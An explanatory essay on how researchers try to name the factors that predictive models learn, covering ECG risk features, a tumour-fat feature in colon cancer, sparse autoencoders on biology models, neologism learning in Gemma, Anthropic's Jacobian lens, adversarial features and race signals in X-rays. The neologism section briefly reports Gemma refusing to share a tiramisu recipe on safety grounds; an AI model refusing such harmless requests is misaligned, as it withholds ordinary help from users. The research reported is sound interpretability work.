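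The same referee said that a missing S wave often accompanies a known fault in the heart's electrical conduction, which also shifts the axis. So the slurring might have been a known sign described in a new way. In reply, the team compared the new features with the axis while holding other standard ECG measurements constant. The first difference in aVL was still associated with sudden death, about as strongly as the axis was. The second difference was associated with dangerous rhythms but not clearly with sudden death. The evidence that the slurring adds something new is therefore good for the first feature and mixed for the second.

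Another referee found it "almost startling" that a single lead mattered so much, and asked how well the others would do. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated both features in every lead and trained twelve new models, each using only one lead. In the first version of the study, the full model had an AUC of about 0.84, the model using only aVL reached 0.79, and several other single-lead models reached 0.82. The two features also predicted sudden death about as well in most other leads as in aVL.

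The signal was therefore spread across the whole ECG, and aVL was just where people could see it best. The team admitted that this contradicted what they had believed. "Slurring in aVL" correctly describes something that goes along with risk, but it is misleading about where the model gets its information.

It also describes only a small part of that information. Either feature alone, measured in aVL, had an AUC of 0.58, which is 0.08 better than guessing. The full model was 0.34 better, so each feature recovers about a quarter of the model's advantage. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the features are rough stand-ins for a shape that was itself only part of the signal. They value the hint about what might be wrong with the heart.

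The hint may point to scar tissue. MRI scans of some high-risk patients showed the kind of fine, widespread scarring that could slow or break up the electrical signal. Obermeyer told Scientific American that this link is preliminary and that nobody has confirmed it with tissue samples.

The Rorschach problem seems more serious here than with the faces. In their replies, Obermeyer and colleagues say that they found the changes in aVL the most visible, and that this was consistent over several runs of the generator. They don't mention a group of strangers giving the same description. The calculations on real traces partly make up for this, since subtracting one reading from the next doesn't depend on what anyone expects to see.

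Doctors who weren't involved have also questioned who the high-risk patients are. *Can AI tell you who needs an ICD?*, by JMM and two colleagues, points out that about a quarter of them died within three months, from any cause. Many may have had their ECG taken because they were already gravely ill, and a defibrillator would do little for them. The three also suspect that the model learned to recognise traces from patients who already had a defibrillator, but Obermeyer's team had excluded such patients from the training data. Above all, they want a randomised trial, and Obermeyer's team agrees that one is needed before the model can guide treatment.

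### Fat cells next to a tumour

In colon cancer, pathologists have learned to recognise a model's factor under the microscope. Ellery Wulczyn and colleagues at Google trained a network on images of tumour tissue to predict how long patients would survive. Known clinical features, such as how far the cancer had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers then used a computer to group small patches of the images that looked alike, much as ACE does. The amount of each group in a patient's tissue explained 73–80% of the variation.

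This is much higher than the 27% for faces, but the comparison is unfair. The 27% is for features that people had put into words and rated by eye, whereas here a computer grouped similar patches and nobody had to describe them. The high figure therefore shows that most of the network's score depends on things visible in small patches of tissue, but not that people could name them all.

One group was strongly linked to a high predicted risk. Its patches showed clusters of tumour cells next to fat (adipose tissue), so the researchers called it the "tumor adipose feature". In a follow-up study, pathologists learned to recognise the feature and judged how widespread it was in 258 cases.

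Patients with widespread fat contact had a hazard ratio of 1.87 compared with patients who had none, meaning that their risk of dying at any given time was 87% higher. For example, if 10% of patients without it died in a year, about 18% of those with widespread fat contact would. The pathologists could therefore get useful information about survival from the feature without running the network.

The pathologists also agreed fairly well with each other about when the feature was widespread, with a kappa of 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. If two pathologists each called the feature widespread in a random quarter of cases, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). A kappa of 0.69 adds 69% of the remaining 37.5 percentage points, so they would agree in about 88% of cases. That is good enough for a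 description to be useful, though they would still disagree about roughly one patient in eight.

Other pathologists had independently described a very similar feature, called SARIFA (stroma areactive invasion front areas), just by looking at tumours. These are places at the edge of a tumour where cancer cells touch fat cells without the layer of connective tissue that usually forms between them. When researchers later compared the two features, they concluded that both reflected the same contact between tumour and fat.

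This makes the tumor adipose feature much more likely to be real, because a network and a group of pathologists are unlikely to make the same mistake. But it also makes the feature a weaker example of a discovery that required a machine. The feature had no name when Wulczyn and colleagues found it, but an attentive pathologist could evidently notice it without help.

### The selection effect

The names in these three studies all use existing words, such as "groomed", "heavy", "slurred" and "fat". This isn't surprising, because a factor that gets no description drops out at the interpretation stage. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure can't produce concepts that are entirely new and not yet understood, as gravity and probability once were.

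This makes it hard to tell from the successes how many factors people could name. Suppose a model uses ten equally important factors, and people can describe only three of them. If the procedure works perfectly, it will return those three, and all of them will pass the test on fresh data. The published result would be the same if people could describe all ten but the researchers stopped after three rounds.

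The share of the signal that the names don't explain is somewhat more informative, but it combines several things. In the mug-shot study, the unexplained 73% may include features that a third or fourth round would have revealed, features people can see but not describe, and features they can't see at all. It also includes error from imprecise ratings.

More rounds could help separate these. Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants first learned to tell the faces apart and then described the difference, so each round tests both whether people can learn the difference and whether they can describe it. Participants who learn to pick the right face but can't write instructions that help newcomers have probably found something like a bird's jizz. If participants don't improve even with plenty of feedback, the difference may be too subtle for them, or the generator may not show it well. Most of the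 rounds published so far produced a name.

Some attempts to name a factor have failed, however. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention a study by Pierson and colleagues in which a network predicted patients' knee pain from X-rays better than clinicians could. There must be something in those knees that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the researchers couldn't isolate it. The difference between men's and women's retinas also remains largely unexplained.

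People can also name only the visible part of a single factor. In the ECG study, they named the part of the signal they could see in lead aVL, but much of the model's information was spread over leads where they noticed nothing. Anyone who knew only the name would think the factor was far more visible than it is.

Using a language model as the interpreter might change which factors can be named. It can process thousands of case notes and may find patterns that no person would. But it still has to describe each factor in words that someone can apply to new cases, so it would probably do no better than the analyst did at naming a factor like the lender's weighted sum.

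Researchers also tend to choose data that suits the method. Generative models work well on faces and ECGs, people look at faces all their lives, and cardiologists have studied ECGs for more than a century. Nobody has comparable experience with columns of timings from a loan application. A team that showed people such columns and got no usable description would have little to publish, so the published cases probably make naming a factor look easier than it is.

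## Features inside models that match no known category

Published cases are a poor guide to how often naming fails. Researchers can measure this better by splitting a model's internal representation into thousands of features, trying to label every one, and counting those they can't label. They usually split the representation with a sparse autoencoder, which Dell and Rambachan also used on the answers about inflation.

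### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a representation rarely stands for one concept. Networks seem to hold far more concepts than they have numbers, because each concept gets its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works only if few concepts occur at once. For example, a sentence may be about rabbits and carrots, but not most other topics.

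A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to recover these directions from the larger model's representations. Its encoder turns a representation *x* into a longer list *z* of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give a common form of the training objective:

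*L* = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute feature values, where λ sets how strongly training favours using few features.

Suppose *x* is (3, 4) and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, with values of 3 and 4, reproduce *x* exactly, and so does the third alone with a value of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. If that direction stood for "rabbit", the autoencoder would have isolated a concept that nobody had specified.

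The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate strong features. In the example, a value of 4.95 gives a lower total than 5 (0.4975 instead of 0.5). Another version therefore drops the penalty, keeps only the *K* largest features and sets the rest to zero.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied sparse autoencoders to Geneformer and scGPT, two networks each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. In Geneformer, each autoencoder turned 1,152 numbers into 4,608 features, with 32 active at a time. The autoencoders reproduced 77–85% of the variation in the representation, depending on the layer. A factor in the other 15–23% would have no feature, so it wouldn't appear even among the unlabelled ones.

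The autoencoder's training objective does not refer to human concepts or to what the larger model does with a direction. Some features may therefore be by-products of the autoencoder, and a second training run can produce a different set. Researchers can check whether the larger model uses a feature by switching it off and seeing whether the predictions change.

### Two ways to label a feature

To label each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped with any known category in databases more than expected by chance. One feature responded most to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division, so he labelled it "cell division". If a database lists 200 of 20,000 genes under cell division, 20 random genes will include 0.2 of them on average, and the chance of including six or more is about one in 30 million.

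A category that matches a feature may not describe it exactly. The 43,241 labelled features in Geneformer have 336,067 matches, an average of almost eight each. Many of these categories probably overlap, but a reader still has to decide which one to use as the feature's name.

The other method has a language model describe each feature from examples that activate it strongly and examples that activate it weakly, as Dell and Rambachan did. A language model then reads further examples and predicts, using only the description, which of them activate the feature. The description's score measures how closely these predictions match the feature's actual values.

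A description's score depends on which examples are in the test. Suppose a feature responds only to rabbits and gets the description "animals". If the test contains 50 passages about rabbits and 50 random passages, only one of which is about another animal, the description will correctly predict the feature's response to 99 of the 100. If the other 50 passages are all about horses and dogs, it will be right about only 50. A description can therefore score well on easy examples even when the feature responds to a narrower or slightly different concept.

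### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some large tests. In one evaluation with 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a classifier using an autoencoder's features did no better than one using the original representation. In another, asking a language model to include a concept in its answer worked better than strengthening the matching feature. After results like these, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

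Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that such tests don't measure what autoencoders are best at. In each test, the researcher already has a concept and wants to detect it or make the model use it. Many other methods can do that, and an autoencoder's features contain less information than the representation they came from. An autoencoder's advantage is that it produces a list of candidate concepts when nobody knows which ones to look for.

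In one example, a language model writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before it starts the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" are already active, and the line ends in "rabbit". Hardly anyone would have thought to test for "rabbit" at that point. In another study, researchers used an autoencoder to look for features of news headlines that predict how many readers engage with them. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful.

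Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that many questions in medicine and social science involve concepts that aren't known in advance, such as which symptoms in patients' records predict how they will fare. Known concepts may still matter more often in practice. For example, someone who wants a chatbot to flatter people less already knows what flattery is. The researchers also concede that their division between known and unknown concepts isn't strict, because autoencoders have begun to do better on some tasks with known concepts.

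The argument by Peng, Movva and colleagues covers fewer unnamed factors than it may seem to, because they call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer. The concept itself can be familiar. For example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not have known that surprising headlines get more clicks. Peng, Movva and colleagues also define concepts by their descriptions in ordinary language, so their argument doesn't cover features that nobody can describe.

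If researchers can describe a feature, they can use the description to label the headlines directly and check whether the concept predicts clicks, so it hardly matters if the original feature missed half of the relevant headlines. Without a description, they can measure the factor only through the autoencoder and have no independent way to notice such mistakes.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well sparse autoencoders find visual concepts that people already know. Their autoencoder learned 16,384 features from photographs without any labels. They then compared these features with the labels in a collection of everyday scenes. For 26% of the labelled classes, at least one feature was a reasonable match, compared with 8% for the best older method. On butterflies, they ranked features by how well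 each separated two similar-looking subspecies, and the high-ranking ones included markings that experts use to tell the subspecies apart.

Testing on known concepts makes sense because new ones have no labels to check the results against. But the method missed most of the known classes by this measure, so it would probably miss many unfamiliar ones too. Beattie and colleagues leave discovering something new to future work.

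### Features that stay unlabelled

Between 41% and 55% of the features in each layer of Geneformer matched nothing in the five databases Kendiukhov used. In scGPT, which he analysed in the same way, 69% of all features had no match.

However, these percentages don't measure how much of the biology has no name. An unlabelled feature might respond to a combination of known categories, or to a known process that the databases don't cover well. It might also be noise, or an intermediate step in the network's calculation, which could explain why labels were rarest around the middle of Geneformer.

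Kendiukhov grouped unlabelled features in four layers by their most important genes, and only 2–3% formed groups of their own. One of these groups contained genes for ribosomal proteins, which biologists know well, so the matching clearly failed to label some features that fit known categories. He then checked which features tend to be active together and found that 95–98.5% of the unlabelled ones belonged to the same clusters as labelled ones.

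Kendiukhov gives three reasons why this isn't strong evidence that the unlabelled features are biologically meaningful. Each layer had only 6–12 clusters, which contained 96–99.5% of its features, so almost any feature would have passed the test. Features may also be active together for statistical reasons that have nothing to do with biology. Finally, he hadn't checked how the unlabelled features respond when an experiment changes a cell. He concludes that most of them probably aren't random noise, but that this doesn't make them biologically meaningful.

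Another useful experiment would be to switch off unlabelled features and measure how the model's predictions change. If predictions got worse for one particular set of genes, biologists could start by investigating those genes. Kendiukhov ran this kind of test on 50 features in Geneformer, but he chose ones with plenty of labels. Switching off a feature typically affected genes that fitted its label 2.36 times as much as other genes. In scGPT the ratio was only 0.98, although that test had to treat all genes as equally active.

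### When every feature gets a label

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses ESMC-6B, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale and the research organisation Biohub had released with a sparse autoencoder. The release included descriptions of all 16,384 features, written by several GPT-5 agents working together. The agents also sorted the features into 14 categories, such as structural motifs (3,096 features) and sites where other molecules bind (2,984).

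The labelled shares don't show that ESMC-6B has no unnamed factors or that half of Geneformer's features are mysterious, because the two models' features were labelled in different ways. The database search used for Geneformer can find no match, but the language model used for ESMC-6B will nearly always write a description when prompted. If it labelled every feature however poor the fit, even a network full of unnamed factors would have a labelled share of 100%. One way to check would be to mix in fake features that respond to randomly chosen proteins. If these also got confident descriptions, having a description would mean very little, and only its score on new proteins could show whether it fit the feature.

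Hu and colleagues used the features to predict which of 161 kinds of reaction an enzyme catalyzes. A simple model given only a list of each protein's 64 strongest features was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for one that used short stretches of the protein's sequence. This is good evidence that the features contain useful information. But the model never used the features' descriptions, so shuffling them would not have changed its accuracy.

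Some evidence supports the descriptions. The description of the most informative feature for hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, refers to the part of the enzyme that does the splitting. The top features for several other classes also have descriptions that make sense. However, even the best feature for hydrolases removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty about whether a protein is one. The predictions draw on many features, so a few convincing descriptions don't explain most predictions.

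Even a correct label can lead readers to overestimate what a model has learned. Some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off, and biologists know many of their targets. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which 48 such genes had been turned down. Geneformer's features usually responded to these changes, but the response matched the gene's known targets in only three of the 48 cases. A feature labelled "cell division" may therefore reflect that certain genes are active together without representing how they control each other.

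### An unexpected factor with a familiar name

In January 2026, two companies reported that a sparse autoencoder had led researchers to a factor they hadn't expected. Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a network trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it, and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) describes how its researchers then examined what the network relied on.

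The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. Goodfire's researchers expected the network to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. They trained an autoencoder on the network's last layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of its success, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments.

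Fragment length is easy to measure, and cancer researchers already use it, but nobody had studied it systematically for Alzheimer's. The researchers could therefore test it without the network. They calculated seven measures of length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates they selected 11 that consistently helped to separate patients from healthy people in the training data. They then tested a simple formula based on the 11 on 25 people from a different study:

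| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are very wide. If 12 of the 25 patients had the disease, moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.08. Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but the intervals overlap so much that the order could easily change in a larger study.

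Goodfire acknowledges this, and adds that the participants all came from a narrow range of backgrounds and places. Its researchers also don't know whether fragment length reflects the disease or how the data were collected. A later test on people with Parkinson's gave an AUC of 0.51, so the formula doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general, but this result doesn't rule out an effect of data collection.

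This is a discovery of an unknown in the sense that Peng, Movva and colleagues have in mind, because the surprise was that fragment length mattered. Fragment length already had a name, and Goodfire's researchers had already tested whether the network's representation contained information about it and found that it did. The autoencoder showed how heavily the diagnosis depended on it. If the nine features had followed something like the invented lender's weighted sum, nobody could have recognised the quantity by comparing it with known measurements.

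### Coining a word that a model can use

When no existing word fits a feature, people can try to coin one. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for such neologisms, also devised a way to teach one to a language model. A language model represents every word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, the word's embedding. Their method adds a new word as follows:

1. Collect pairs of answers to the same request, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
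2. Put the new word into each request, for example by adding "Give me a ___ answer."
3. Adjust only the new word's embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the first answer and less likely to give the second.

The rest of the model stays frozen, so its answers don't change when the word isn't used. Training adjusts the embedding *E* to minimise the average of a loss *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻) over the data, where *x* is the request, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the other one.

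Two of the first demonstrations each taught Google's Gemma model a new word for a concept that people already had. One word made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length. The other made its answers more varied. Without that word, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, so it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a random target even after 100 guesses. Adding the word raised this chance considerably.

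A third word was instead meant to tell people something about the model. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and rated them itself, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. Asking for answers that were extremely good in this sense produced effusive, richly worded text with an average rating of 3.8. Asking for the opposite produced answers with an average rating of 3.2, including a refusal to share a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. People learned about Gemma's standards by reading these answers, so the word was useful mainly for producing examples on request.

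### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained one of their new words on wrong answers, without telling Gemma what the answers had in common. When they asked Gemma to describe the new words, it said such answers showed "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A description like this could be made up, so the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. They tried it on seven concepts, using both one-word synonyms suggested by Gemma and longer descriptions. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the examples used in training:

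| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, but a stronger model, Gemini, produced them by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word. Some of the answers also displayed the behaviour they were supposed to describe, so Gemini may sometimes have inferred the concept from that behaviour instead of from Gemma's description of itself.

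Gemma's synonyms for the new words are even harder to interpret as reports of what the words had come to mean, because they seem to be left over from before training. The researchers initially set the embedding for short answers to that of an unrelated word, "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". They set the embedding for the word "like" to that of another unrelated word, "single", and the synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single".

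A description can also change a model's output without being useful to a person. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini, a different model, cut the typical answer from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would take "lack" to mean "brief", so Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym.

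People can understand the description of wrong answers, but it would give them the wrong idea. Its instructions are to produce random strings of characters, misspellings and refusals to engage. Following them made Gemma's answers even worse than the training examples, which explains the 127%. But a reader would not guess from them that the concept was simply incorrect answers. Only a test with people would show whether a description informs them.

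All seven concepts also had ordinary names from the start, so the researchers could tell whether a description was right. They came closer to an unnamed factor with a word for answers that Gemini scored as more probable than a reference answer, which people have no obvious way to see in a text. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. It had evidently learned something about which answers Gemini scores as probable, but the success rate doesn't show what it learned.

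### Which representations a model can put into words

Asking a model about its own factors can only work if it has some way to report them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the internal representation that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to output that word, either immediately or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens and can use it at any point in a text to list the words the model is closest to being able to output.

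They then measured how much of a concept's representation consists of such directions. To get the representation of soccer, for example, they asked the model to talk about soccer and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Together, the 16 best-fitting word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation.

The small part matters most for what the model reports. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, they could swap soccer for rugby in its internal representation before it answered. Across many categories, swapping only the small part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping only the large remainder, at the same strength, did so 5% of the time, and never when the researchers stopped it from influencing the small part. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language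 models* (2026) compares this to how people can describe an image that comes to mind but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

What a model can report also depends on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage about past events. When Claude had to continue the text, it used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the lens output. When it was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was still reading the same passage. A model can use a property without being ready to name it. A well-chosen question can make the property nameable, but the person asking has to know roughly what to ask about.

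Researchers can often identify something in a representation that is missing from the model's own account, such as the part of speech of a word, so the 93% doesn't measure how much people can't name. The results suggest that a model's own account may leave out most of what the model represents, including factors that people could describe if they found them another way.

The lens is even less suited to a factor without a name, because it has directions only for concepts expressed by a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues have extended it to some longer phrases, but these still consist of existing words. Even a neologism trained by the method above wouldn't appear, because the model can read the new word but can't produce it. If a language model assessed loan applications using an unnamed factor, the lens could at most show some neighbouring words, perhaps "hurry"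 or "phone", and an analyst might well mistake one of them for the factor.

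## Telling a real factor from a proxy or an artefact

People who know what a factor is often also know when to distrust it. If a survey found that children with bigger feet read better, any teacher would suspect that those children were older. Foot size would be a proxy, a factor that predicts only because it correlates with something else that matters. The side markers that the COVID-19 networks relied on were an artefact, a factor produced by how people collected or processed the data. Any radiologist would know that the markers were unrelated to the disease.

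The analyst at the invented lender has no such knowledge about her weighted sum. It may be a proxy for a broker's involvement or an artefact of a slow server. A pattern due to a broker could last for years, while one due to the server would have ended when the server recovered. She has only the sum's record of past predictions to help her judge which it is.

### Green, grue and a factor without a record

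The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a good fit to past data proves less than it seems to. Buckner (2020) applies this argument to machine learning in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

Goodman called something "grue" if people examine it before some future date *t* and it is green, or if they don't examine it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after *t*. Examining more emeralds before *t* doesn't help us choose between the two claims, because each new one fits both.

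The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject it, because the same objection could be made to "green". Suppose "bleen" applies to blue things examined before *t* and to green things not examined before *t*. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, and that definition also mentions a date.

Goodman concluded that "green" is better only because it is entrenched, meaning that people have a long record of using it to make predictions. The philosopher W. V. Quine added a reason to trust that record. Evolution shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive, such as the similarity among green things. However, he regarded this sense of similarity as a starting point that sciences gradually leave behind as they mature.

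An unnamed factor has no record. The lender's analyst could compare the rule "a high sum means default" with the rule "a high sum means default until the app's next update, and a low sum means default afterwards". Both fit the 100,000 old loans equally well. If the factor were income, nobody would take the second rule seriously, because updating an app doesn't change how income helps a borrower repay. But an update that rearranged the app's screens might reverse what a high sum means, and the analyst doesn't know enough about the sum to tell whether it would.

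She can respond by building a track record for the sum. Every scientific term was new once, and each month in which the sum correctly ranks new applicants seems to count in its favour, though the record covers only the conditions in which she has tested it. There will always be another grue-like rule that fits everything so far and fails next year, but "green" has the same problem, so this isn't a special objection to unnamed factors.

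She can also learn from how other factors of the same kind have performed. Björkegren and Grissen's phone-based models, for example, did worse on a later group of people, so she can expect her sum to lose some accuracy too, even without knowing what it measures.

### Features that people can't see

Image recognition provided a large test of whether predictive factors that people don't notice can hold up on new data. Researchers had found that a change to a photograph of a panda, too slight for anyone to see, could make a network classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Many researchers assumed that the networks had fitted random noise in their training data.

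In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the networks were using real patterns. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes coded as *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, so its sign tends to match the class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to every picture. Suppose the average is 0.3, but an invisible change can lower each product by 0.5. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust.

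To test whether such features were enough to recognise pictures, they built a training set that looked completely mislabelled:

1. They took a picture, such as a dog, and chose a different class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as a cat. People still saw a dog.
3. They labelled the picture "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set.
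4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, unaltered ones.

In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, so that every dog became a "cat", for example. The table gives the share of ordinary pictures that the new networks classified correctly:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | Restricted ImageNet (larger pictures) |
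|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the most convincing evidence. A person who learned from those pictures would call every dog a cat and get nearly everything wrong, but the network correctly labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned from the invisible changes. One critic, Gabriel Goh, calculated that visible features could have leaked into the version with random labels and produced a little of its accuracy, but with the fixed rule, any such leak would have lowered the accuracy.

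The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be several causes.

They also conclude that explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model if the model relies on such features. That goes too far, because their definition concerns only how easily a small change reverses a feature. A two-millisecond difference in a heart trace would also be invisible and easy to reverse, yet people could measure and understand it.

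### Useful artefacts

Success on new pictures shows that these features aren't noise. Buckner argues that predictive success doesn't make them real properties of dogs and cats, because artefacts can predict too. A lens flare in a photograph reveals where the light came from, but the lens partly creates the flare, and nobody standing in the scene would have seen it. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine when he cycled past. The jagged pattern he saw was an excellent sign that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

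Buckner's example closest to machine learning comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots the correct value. Adding more waves moves this error closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. Engineers can use this effect, called the Gibbs phenomenon, to locate the jump exactly, but they would get the signal's height wrong if they read it off the sum there. Buckner suspects that the many layers of a neural network could produce similar side effects, which would predict well but mislead a scientist who took them for part of nature.

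He raises two difficulties himself. First, people can't call a feature an artefact just because they don't recognise it. Many birds have a type of colour receptor that people lack, so plumage that looks dull to people may look striking to birds. Second, what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams wanted hundreds of lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so the flares weren't artefacts there.

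To tell the two apart, Buckner suggests looking for the same feature in networks of different designs. Ilyas and colleagues had already run a similar test with five designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by pictures altered to fool the original network, which suggests that they share features with it. These features are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one network. They could still be an artefact shared by networks that process images in similar ways, just as lens flares can appear in photographs from many different cameras.

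Researchers still disagree about what these features are. Freiesleben thinks networks use reliable concepts that people don't, but considers it an open question whether people could understand them. He also thinks networks weigh the evidence wrongly, since a panda's shape should overrule any gibbon-like texture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store more concepts than they have numbers for. On that view, an altered picture could exploit the overlap between the network's directions, and its invisible changes needn't correspond to anything in ordinary pictures. This explanation would still have to account for the networks that learned from those changes.

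### Race in chest X-rays

A study of medical images shows how hard it can be to find the source of a signal, even for a large team. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Whatever in the image allows the prediction has no name.

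On chest X-rays from three large collections, the networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.94–0.99, and with AUCs of 0.96–0.98 when the team trained them on one collection and tested them on another. Networks for other images reached 0.81 on mammograms and 0.87–0.90 on chest CT scans from new hospitals. Radiologists generally believed identifying race from such images was almost impossible. Gichoya and colleagues don't report a formal test of that belief, but *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared a newer model with board-certified radiologists and found that the model picked up significantly more about patients' race than the radiologists did.

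The team then tried to explain the result. For some candidates, they checked how well the candidate alone predicted race:

| Candidate | AUC of the candidate alone | AUC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Recorded diagnoses | up to 0.61 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.65 | above 0.95 |

They tested other candidates by removing them and checking whether the networks still worked. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, but the AUC was still 0.94–0.96 after they cut off the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, though some bone may have remained visible. Among patients without any recorded finding, the AUC was still about 0.94, so disease doesn't seem to be necessary. This fits less well with the AUC of only 0.75 for a network trained on data in which diseases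 were equally common in each group. Balancing data usually means discarding images, which might account for some of the drop.

The signal also had no particular location. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the X-ray as with the whole. The team filtered some images so heavily that its own radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays, and the networks still performed well. Even with images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, they did better than guessing.

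These tests don't rule out a combination of many weak clues. Adding up 200 unrelated measurements, each with an AUC of only 0.55, could give an AUC of about 0.96 if each measurement follows a bell curve. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that several features together might explain part of the result, but the handful they combined reached an AUC of only 0.65.

They thought differences in how hospitals take X-rays were an unlikely explanation, because the networks also worked at other hospitals and with images from a single type of equipment. In two of the collections, all patients had also gone through the same process, "presumably independently of race". William Lotter cast doubt on that assumption in 2024 by showing that technical settings for taking and processing X-rays influence what such networks predict about race, partly because of biases in the original collections. Adjusting for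 the settings also reduced diagnostic models' known tendency to miss disease in some groups of patients.

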